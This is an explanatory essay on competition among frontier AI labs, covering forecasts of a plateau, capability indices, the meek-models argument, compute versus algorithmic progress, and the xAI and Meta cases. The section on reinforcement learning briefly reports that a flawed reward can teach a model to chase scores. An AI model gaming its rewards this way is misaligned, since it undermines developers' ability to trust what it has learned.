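It may be fairly common for a new version of a model to be worse than the one before it. In the scores that Epoch AI used to study the speed of progress, OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.9 on the ECI, about four points below the March original. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 is 1.3 points below Claude 2, and Google's May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.5 points below the previous one. The error margins overlap in all three pairs, so no single decline is certain. A lab whose new version is worse can usually go back to the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The lab keeps the capability it had but loses the time it spent on the new version, during which its rivals kept working.

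### Three forecasts of a plateau

Rising cost is the most serious of these possibilities for AI, and since 2024 several writers have suggested that it was ending rapid progress.

In April 2024, thirteen months after GPT-4's release, Marcus argued in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that progress in large language models (LLMs) was slowing. Marcus plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores had jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but had hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Because scores near the top of a test have little room to rise, Marcus also looked at the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections, where models were still far below good human players, and found the same pattern. Five to seven newer models had reached GPT-4's level, but none was clearly ahead of it. Marcus tentatively concluded that the wall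 "may finally be approaching".

Lee reached a similar view that November in Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*. The transformer is the design that nearly all large language models use. Within a few days, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg had reported disappointment inside the leading labs. OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and Anthropic had delayed its largest model. Lee suspected that labs would keep being disappointed as they scaled up transformers.

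Newport wrote *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Newport thought GPT-5 was slightly better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others, and noted that over 4,000 users had petitioned OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. According to Newport, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved through *pretraining*, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, but after GPT-4 more pretraining brought smaller improvements. The labs then turned to *post-training*, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared this to souping up a car instead of building a faster one, and expected incremental improvements but no more large leaps.

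All three writers were largely right about the releases they discussed. On Epoch AI's scores, GPT-4 Turbo was only 1.5 points better than the GPT-4 of a year earlier. Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and scored 137, five points below OpenAI's o1 from two months before. GPT-5 beat o3-pro, the previous best, by just over a point.

### What happened after the forecasts

The forecasts were wrong. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record on its index between December 2021 and December 2025 and looked for a change in how fast the record rose. It tried 5,000 possible dates, fitting one straight line to the scores before each date and another to the scores after it. The best fit was at 8 April 2024, the day before OpenAI released the version of GPT-4 Turbo that prompted Marcus's article. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

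To see how much this result depends on a few models, Epoch AI redrew the sample 2,000 times. The bent line beat a single straight line in about 90% of the samples on one standard criterion and in 80% on a stricter one. The speed-up could plausibly be from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and its date from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, which would also get steeper but has no turning point. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore better than the evidence for when it did.

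METR's time horizons, a different kind of test, give a similar result. The horizons are measured at a 50% success rate, and their growth accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The horizon was about five minutes for the first GPT-4 and under seven for the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. It reached 19 minutes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, 39 with o1 in December, and 137 with GPT-5 in August 2025. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was nearly five hours, with an uncertainty range from under two hours to about twenty.

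Progress since GPT-5 provides a test of Newport's forecast. GPT-5 set a record of 150 when it came out, and over the next 15 months the record rose 24 points, reaching 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is about 19 points a year, or about 17 if three of the points came from a re-estimation of the scale. Both rates are above the 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI found for April 2024 to December 2025, so there was no plateau.

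Newport mistook the limits of one method for the limits of the field. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Newport knew about this change but expected too little from it. Changes of method can also affect who leads. OpenAI regained the top spot in September 2024 with its first reasoning models and kept it for more than six months.

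Newport also quoted Marcus as saying that few companies found 2025's models much more useful than 2024's. Higher benchmark scores cannot settle whether he is right, because their practical value is in dispute. But his claim is about how much the progress was worth, and a lab could fall behind in usefulness as well as in test scores.

AI technology has so far kept advancing across the field as a whole, although the pace has varied and labs' spending to sustain it has risen steeply. A single lab, however, can stall. OpenAI's best public score did not improve in the four months between o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025, even though it released GPT-4.5 in between. That was long enough for Google to pass OpenAI in March, and OpenAI did not regain the lead for three weeks. Followers can stall too, in which case the leader pulls away while the field keeps advancing.

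### Who gains from diminishing returns

If progress eventually slows, the slowdown may hurt the leading lab. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns to compute gradually erase the advantage that higher spending gives over "meek" models, which are trained on a small, fixed budget.

The argument uses a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. In their main version, a model trained with *C* FLOP in the most efficient way has a loss of

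1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.7 by about 30%, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Suppose that two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. The meek developer spends $1,000 every year, while the leader multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year, matching the historical growth of the largest training runs. Each year, cheaper chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. (The second figure comes from an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Marcus had complained that others were misreading this estimate as a doubling of capability.) The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold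 a year, and the leader's about fourteenfold.

The difference in loss starts at zero and grows as the leader increasingly outspends the meek developer. With these numbers, it peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It then shrinks, because the leader's loss is close to the floor while the meek developer's is still falling. After ten years it is 0.09, although by then the leader spends over 300,000 times as much. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues find that the peak comes after about ten years with an older estimate of how loss falls with compute.

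Gundlach and colleagues' own data support their argument only in part. The best models that are cheap to run have quickly closed in on the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This helps users, but a cheap model can come from the same lab as the best one, so it is weak evidence about whether followers catch up. When they compared models by training cost, for which they had to use the number of parameters as a rough stand-in, the gap looked constant or even growing. They are also unsure whether their model applies when labs train on data generated by AI models or use reinforcement learning, where an AI model can learn things that no human text contains. Labs turned to these methods in 2024.

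### A bounded and an unbounded metric

Gundlach and two co-authors of the original paper returned to the question with Fogelson, Brown and colleagues in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). The paper shows that when two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, what happens to the gap between them depends on how one measures performance.

If the metric has an upper limit, the gap always shrinks to nothing eventually, because performance never falls as compute grows and both developers approach the same limit, one sooner than the other. If the metric has no upper limit, the gap nearly always persists or grows. Among metrics that grow in a regular way, the exceptions are those that rise more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which increases by only 0.7 when compute is squared from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP.

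An example shows both outcomes. Suppose a model works through tasks step by step and fails a task if it gets any step wrong. Two developers' models both start with an error rate of 8% per step. Each year, the follower cuts its model's error rate to half of what it was, and the leader cuts its model's to a quarter. One customer needs 20-step tasks done correctly, and the success rate on those cannot exceed 100%. Another wants to hand over the longest task that the model completes half the time, and that length has no limit.

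| Year | Follower's error per step | Leader's error per step | Follower's success on 20 steps | Leader's success on 20 steps | Follower's longest task | Leader's longest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% | 19% | 19% | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 44% | 67% | 17 steps | 34 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 67% | 90% | 34 steps | 138 steps |
| 3 | 1% | 0.125% | 82% | 98% | 69 steps | 554 steps |
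| 5 | 0.25% | 0.008% | 95% | 99.8% | 277 steps | 8,872 steps |

For the first customer, the leader's advantage is largest in the first two years, at 23 or 24 percentage points, and falls to about 5 points by year 5. The second customer, comparing the same two models in year 5, would pay a lot more for the leader's model because it can complete tasks 32 times as long as the follower's can.

Fogelson and colleagues give a similar example from chess. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger program. But the leader can keep pulling away when strength is measured against other programs.

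The distinction also explains some of the pessimism about scaling. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to MMLU-Pro scores and finds that at the high end, ten times as much compute adds only one or two percentage points. The fitted curve levels off near 95%, so the gains had to shrink regardless of what the models were learning. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the capability score behind the ECI, by contrast, rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, which has no upper limit. On that scale, a leader whose compute keeps growing faster than a follower's would extend its lead by about the same number of points each year.

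Switching between two metrics that rank the models in the same order changes the size of the gap but not how many years the follower is behind. In the example, the follower's error rate in year 5 equals the leader's halfway through year 3, so the follower is two and a half years behind for either customer, up from one year in year 2. A follower can therefore narrow the gap on a bounded test while falling further behind in time.

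At the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, a developer on a fixed budget takes 1.8 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one. If such a developer had matched GPT-4 in March 2023, it would now be about 20 months behind the leader. The best open-weight models are only two to seven months behind, so their makers must be spending more each year, learning from the leaders, or both. The meek-models argument describes a follower that does neither.

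Even when models converge in performance, the rewards may remain unequal. Fogelson and colleagues note that some prizes, such as a contract for the highest-scoring model, go to the best model however small its margin. Convergence can also take many years, and the gap may widen first.

The effect of a slowdown on a lead thus depends partly on what slows down. If algorithms stop improving in Gundlach and colleagues' model, while chips still get cheaper and the leader's budget still grows, the gap in loss peaks at 0.44 after nearly eight years instead of 0.20 after 3.3. The follower falls further behind, and for longer, because it has lost its main source of progress that requires no extra spending. The effect is similar if leaders continue to discover better algorithms but keep them secret, although Fogelson and colleagues expect eventual convergence on bounded metrics as long as some progress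 is shared. But if the leader nears a limit on what customers need, it has little left to gain from its larger budget, and every follower that is still improving gets closer.

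## How money becomes a better model, and where the link fails

The third step of the argument for overtaking is that money yields better models. A lab buys chips, power, data and staff, uses them to run experiments, puts the best ideas into a final training run, and refines the result into a product. Any of these stages can fail however much the lab spends, and a bigger budget helps some stages more than others.

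### Chips, power, data and staff

Most of the money goes to compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year.

A lab with enough money may still be unable to buy the chips it wants. American export controls limit which chips Chinese labs can buy, and China's own chip makers are behind, so those labs may have to rent chips through the cloud or smuggle them in, as Epoch AI notes. Supply is also tight outside China. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, and argues that a sharp acceleration in compute production would require dramatic economic changes. A single lab can increase its compute faster than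 the total supply grows by outbidding other users, but it pays more to get that compute quickly. Anthropic mainly blamed its operating loss in the third quarter on expensive short-term computing contracts.

Data matters more than its share of the budget suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. These proportions may differ at the frontier, because the runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP run. Data gives a lab an edge only if rivals cannot get it, and any follower could have used the text in this study because it was all public.

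As for staff, Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, and at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000. But researchers without chips cannot test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

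If a lab gets ten times the compute but keeps the same staff, it progresses 2.8 times as fast. To progress ten times as fast, it needs ten times the staff as well. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but it is plausible that extra money spent only on compute or only on staff soon buys less progress.

### Experiments

Denain and Wu found that experiments and other development work take most of a lab's research compute. The amount of compute this work needs is also growing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Among the innovations that needed a lot of compute, the requirement has doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically,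 which suggests that many useful ideas took little compute to develop.

Small experiments can also mislead, because some methods are worthwhile only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that could afford only the smaller test might drop the idea.

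The bigger the final training run, the more a lab loses if a new method fails, so Epoch AI suggests that rich labs may stick to proven methods while poorer ones take more risks. Managers also have to divide the chips between research teams, the final run and paying customers, and they can back the wrong idea whatever their budget.

### The final run and the stages after it

The final training run costs less than people tend to think. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If a lab gets 40% of that speed in practice, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, or under 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, enough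 to finish the run in two days if OpenAI could devote all its chips to it.

Reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, can go wrong in its own way. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses the problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated task environments. If the reward in even one of them is flawed, intensive training can amplify bad behaviour and teach the model to chase scores.

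A lab may also hold back a finished model or postpone the next one. In November, Anthropic's best model scored 186.3 on the company's internal version of the ECI, and its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That month, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

### The scaling law

Before paying for a large run, a lab can estimate what it will get. It trains a series of smaller models, plots their loss against their size and training data, and extends the curve. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give the best-known version of this *scaling law*, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. In simplified notation, it is

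*L* = *E* + *A* × *N*^(−*a*) + *B* × *D*^(−*b*)

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The other letters are constants that researchers find by experiment. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP. More parameters shrink the second term and more text shrinks the third, so a lab that trains a huge network on too little text wastes money.

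If the lab splits its compute optimally, the loss depends on compute alone. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues used for this case gives a loss of 1.90 at 10^24 FLOP, 1.84 at 10^25, 1.80 at 10^26 and 1.77 at 10^27.

The law is useful because it predicts the result of a large run before anyone has made it, as long as that run uses the same recipe and kind of data as the small ones. But the lab with the largest run doesn't necessarily have the best model. The constants depend on the recipe, so a lab with better methods can reach the same loss with less compute. The law also covers only pretraining, and loss is an imperfect guide to what a finished model can do.

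The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show that pretraining loss is an imperfect guide to capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904 on OpenAI's scale, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale and score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. The later models improved mainly through reinforcement learning. This also uses compute, so a lab could still have bought these gains, but only by spending the money on that stage of training.

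### The MIT study

Mertens and colleagues, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from a lab's "secret sauce", meaning methods that its rivals lack. They collected scores on the MMLU-Pro test for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then estimated each model's training compute from its parameters and training text, and fitted the equation

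ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + 0.789 × log₁₀(*C*) + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

The left side is the log-odds of the model's score *y*, corrected for lucky guesses, and *C* is the model's training compute. The term *δ* depends on when the model came out and captures progress that all developers share. The term *ν* depends on the developer and captures its secret sauce. The remainder, *ε*, is specific to the individual model.

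Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. A model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times, and 91% with a thousand times.

The equation also converts the other terms into compute. The time effect for the last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, so the methods of early 2023 would have needed 10^0.877, or about 7.5, times as much compute to reach the same score.

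Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance and the developer explains 14%. Nearly half remains unexplained. Among the major developers' models alone, compute explains 45%.

Developers differ a great deal in how efficiently they use compute. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. Some of that efficiency may depend on other models' compute, since a small model can learn from a larger one whose training compute isn't counted. The estimates for the leading labs are very imprecise. OpenAI's effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, so a rough 95% interval runs from a fifth of small developers' efficiency to more than 500 times it. Anthropic's and xAI's effects are about as uncertain. The study is therefore good evidence that some developers use compute more efficiently than others,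 but weak evidence about whether the leading labs do.

Models from the same developer also differ in efficiency. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. With equal compute, the first would score 65% and the second 35%. Some of the spread comes from models that their makers tuned for other purposes, and some may come from errors in the compute estimates. Even so, a lab cannot count on its next model being as efficient as its last.

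### Why the study credits compute at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Compute's share rises from 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The first two columns below break down the change in log-odds from an early frontier model to a late one. The last column compares the smallest models from major developers that score at least 15%.

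| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's secret sauce | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

In the first column, compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 used its compute unusually poorly. In the last column, better methods let developers reach the same score with a fiftieth of the compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that secret sauce helps labs build cheap models more than it helps them advance the frontier, and that a firm or country is unlikely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

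The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If the true figure were a tenth of that and the other coefficients stayed the same, compute would contribute +2.1 instead of +2.9, and the model's own effect would be −0.5 instead of −1.3. When Mertens and colleagues dropped the outside estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the latest frontier model, as in the second column. Compute still contributed the most, but about twice as much as shared progress instead of four times as much.

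GPT-4.5 was not the best model of its time either, because o1 had already scored higher on the ECI. The study leaves out o1 and other reasoning models because the data do not record the compute they use while answering.

Returns to compute also look lower for large models. When Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on the 61 models from major developers that used the most compute, the coefficient fell from 0.789 to 0.467. At the lower value, three successive tenfold increases in compute would raise a score from 50% to 61%, then 72%, then 80%. This regression also implies that shared progress multiplied effective compute by about 50, compared with 7.5 in the headline result. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that methods mattered more for these large models than the headline result implies.

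### Kaplan's statement

Kaplan takes nearly the opposite view. In the December article, he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many with considerably less. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan was the first author of one of the early papers on scaling laws, in 2020, so he is unlikely to underrate scale.

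The figure covers all of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that it includes reinforcement learning. But in a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's highest-scoring released model, so the statement does not show that the company reached its best public score with a small run.

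OpenAI's history partly supports Kaplan's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's loss figures as showing that pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the progress came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

Pretraining progress then sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's published log-perplexity, another name for loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The figures alone don't show how much of the acceleration came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

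### How fast methods improve

Researchers express algorithmic progress as a yearly gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because the term also covers better data. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP matches a run of 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP from two years earlier.

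Other estimates vary widely. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives the highest estimate of how quickly the cost of reaching an existing capability level falls. One commenter there called it an overestimate, partly because developers increasingly train later models to do well on benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public data and recipes in small models, 2019–2025 | about 1.9× |
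| Estimate used by Gundlach and colleagues | Compute for a given performance halving every eight months | 2.8× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro, 2023 to early 2025 | about 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Progress across many benchmarks | about 6× |
| *Catch-up algorithmic progress* | Reaching a level that other models have already reached | up to 60× |

(The first and third figures convert totals for the whole period into yearly rates. The first also assumes that gains from data and recipes multiply.)

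The growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues used for spending on the largest runs and for chip prices imply that compute in those runs grew about fivefold a year. Compute then supplied about 60% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, if methods improved 2.8-fold a year, and a little under half if they improved sixfold. So whether compute or methods contributed more depends on how fast methods improved, which is still uncertain. If a lab's runs stop growing, as Kaplan thinks they could, any further gains have to come from methods.

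### How far the two views fit together

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different periods. The MIT data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were new. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of these models to their analysis, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. Kaplan's period includes nearly two more years of reinforcement learning.

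The choice of test matters less. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress multiplied effective compute by 11 instead of 7.5, and that the spread within developers was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Compute still accounted for about three quarters of frontier performance.

A more important difference is what counts as compute. The MIT study counts only the training of each finished model. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion on experiments and finds a method that halves the cost of a $500 million run. In the regression, the model would appear more efficient, even though the efficiency came from spending. Kaplan, by contrast, calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since a lab needs it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. He claims that the size of a single run no longer indicates how capable the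 model will be.

Compute and methods also reinforce each other. In experiments discussed in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, switching from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer was worth about six times as much compute at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as much at 10^17. If two labs train at those two scales and both switch, the richer lab's advantage grows from 100 times the compute to the equivalent of about 470 times, measured by what the LSTM would have needed. A published method can therefore widen the gap between labs even if they all adopt it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that some advances help even small models, while others, often the biggest, show their benefits only at larger scales.

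The MIT study attributes the whole improvement of the frontier to larger training runs, but Kaplan says that methods contributed more. For 2026, Kaplan is probably closer to the truth, because he knows how much compute Anthropic used, while the MIT study depends on a guess about one OpenAI model. However, he speaks for only one lab, and neither source measures how much each lab spent on the experiments behind its models.

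### Whether money is necessary or sufficient

Money is not sufficient, since GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but was the weaker model. A lab does appear to need a large budget to lead, however. Epoch AI argues that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the whole difference through better ideas, copying and training on other models' outputs, though it does not rule this out. The budget has to cover years of experiments, so the modest price of a single 10^26-FLOP run does not mean a newcomer could lead cheaply.

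The MIT figures give a rough idea of how much it helps to have *more* money than every rival. Suppose two equally efficient labs each release one model, and the unexplained differences between models follow a bell curve as wide as the one behind the 41-fold spread. A lab with twice its rival's training compute would then have the better model about 63% of the time, and a lab with ten times as much about 87% of the time. The odds may be higher for flagship models, because labs choose the best of several candidates and part of the spread comes from specialised models. But a rival that spends twice as much as the leader could easily still have the worse model.

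## Labs whose spending and results came apart

The five American labs with the most computing power have had very different results. xAI and Meta spent heavily and trailed. Google trailed for two years before it led. OpenAI and Anthropic, the leaders of late 2026, also spend enormous sums, so both leading and trailing labs have spent heavily.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and it is now called SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later. GPT-5 scored three points higher on the ECI and was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a seventh as much.

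| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | Cost at one assumed price | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | speculative | $690 million | 147.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | likely | $7 million | 145.0 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | speculative | $92 million | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | likely | $8 million | 148.4 |
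| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | likely | $13 million | 149.7 |

The cost column again assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed. It converts the size of each run into dollars and does not show what any of these labs paid.

The comparison with GPT-5 depends on two uncertain estimates of training compute. If the estimate for Grok 4 were three times too high and the one for GPT-5 three times too low, the two runs would be about the same size. Even if both estimates are right, the result is not very surprising, because the spread between models in the MIT study implies that a lab with 7.6 times its rival's training compute would still have the worse model about one time in six.

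Errors of that size would not change the overall result of the comparison with the Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Grok 4 with about a fiftieth of the compute. It came out nine and a half months later, but if methods improve sixfold a year, that explains only a fourfold saving, leaving a difference of about twelvefold. Qwen3 came out just 16 days after Grok 4, used about a hundredth of the compute, and scored two points lower. These figures may overstate Qwen3's efficiency if Alibaba trained it to do well on benchmarks or used the outputs of stronger models.

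Grok 4 did better on some individual tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it scored about 16%, nearly twice the previous best for a commercial model.

xAI's total compute makes Grok 4 look less like a case of a rich lab losing to a poorer one. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 14 million H100-days, or ten weeks on all of the roughly 200,000 chips that xAI then had at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, according to Epoch AI. It could have finished GPT-5's run in five days if it had used all its chips. OpenAI therefore had far more compute left for experiments. xAI probably outspent OpenAI on the final run, but OpenAI almost certainly outspent xAI on everything that came before it.

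By April 2026 xAI was further behind on the ECI. Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9, a point below GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Six days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3. xAI did better on other scales. In August, Grok 4.6 tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for first place on Artificial Analysis's index of agentic tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). It also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the broader Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis's *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

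Musk has conceded that Anthropic is ahead. In September 2025 he said that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". In July 2026, after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, he called it "obviously currently the leader in AI". Both remarks are in the Washington Examiner's *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026). On 10 November he said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, but that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026).

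Musk's forecasts have often been too optimistic. He originally expected to release Grok 5 by the end of 2025. In mid-September 2026 he said that Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, would finish training that week, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Eight weeks later the model had finished pretraining but was only starting reinforcement learning. Musk gave engineering as one reason for the delay. xAI had written its own systems in C and C++ to replace the software it used for reinforcement learning and for running models, and had extensively revised its fine-tuning examples, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

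xAI has meanwhile become both a supplier and a customer of the lab it was trying to beat. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year, as clawdbytes (2026) notes in a summary of Epoch AI's research. Colossus 1 alone is about half of the computing capacity that xAI used at the end of 2025. In October Musk confirmed that xAI's Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5 and other companies' models for some answers, according to Miranda (2026), in *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA*. SpaceX's investors may therefore get a good return on the data centres even if Grok never leads.

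### Meta

Meta had been close to the front in 2024 with Llama 3.1. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models to a poor reception, and it never released Behemoth, the largest one it had announced. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, but the one Meta released ranked 32nd. Some people accused Meta of training on test questions, which a Meta executive said was "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026).

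Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by spending heavily. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also tried to hire researchers from its rivals, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had offered some of them signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's capital spending for 2025 was about $72 billion, although much of that serves its advertising business and social networks. Epoch AI estimates that the new unit had the equivalent of about a million H100 chips at the end of the year. The figure could be from 0.6 to 1.6 million, because outsiders don't know how Meta divides its chips between the unit and the rest of the company.

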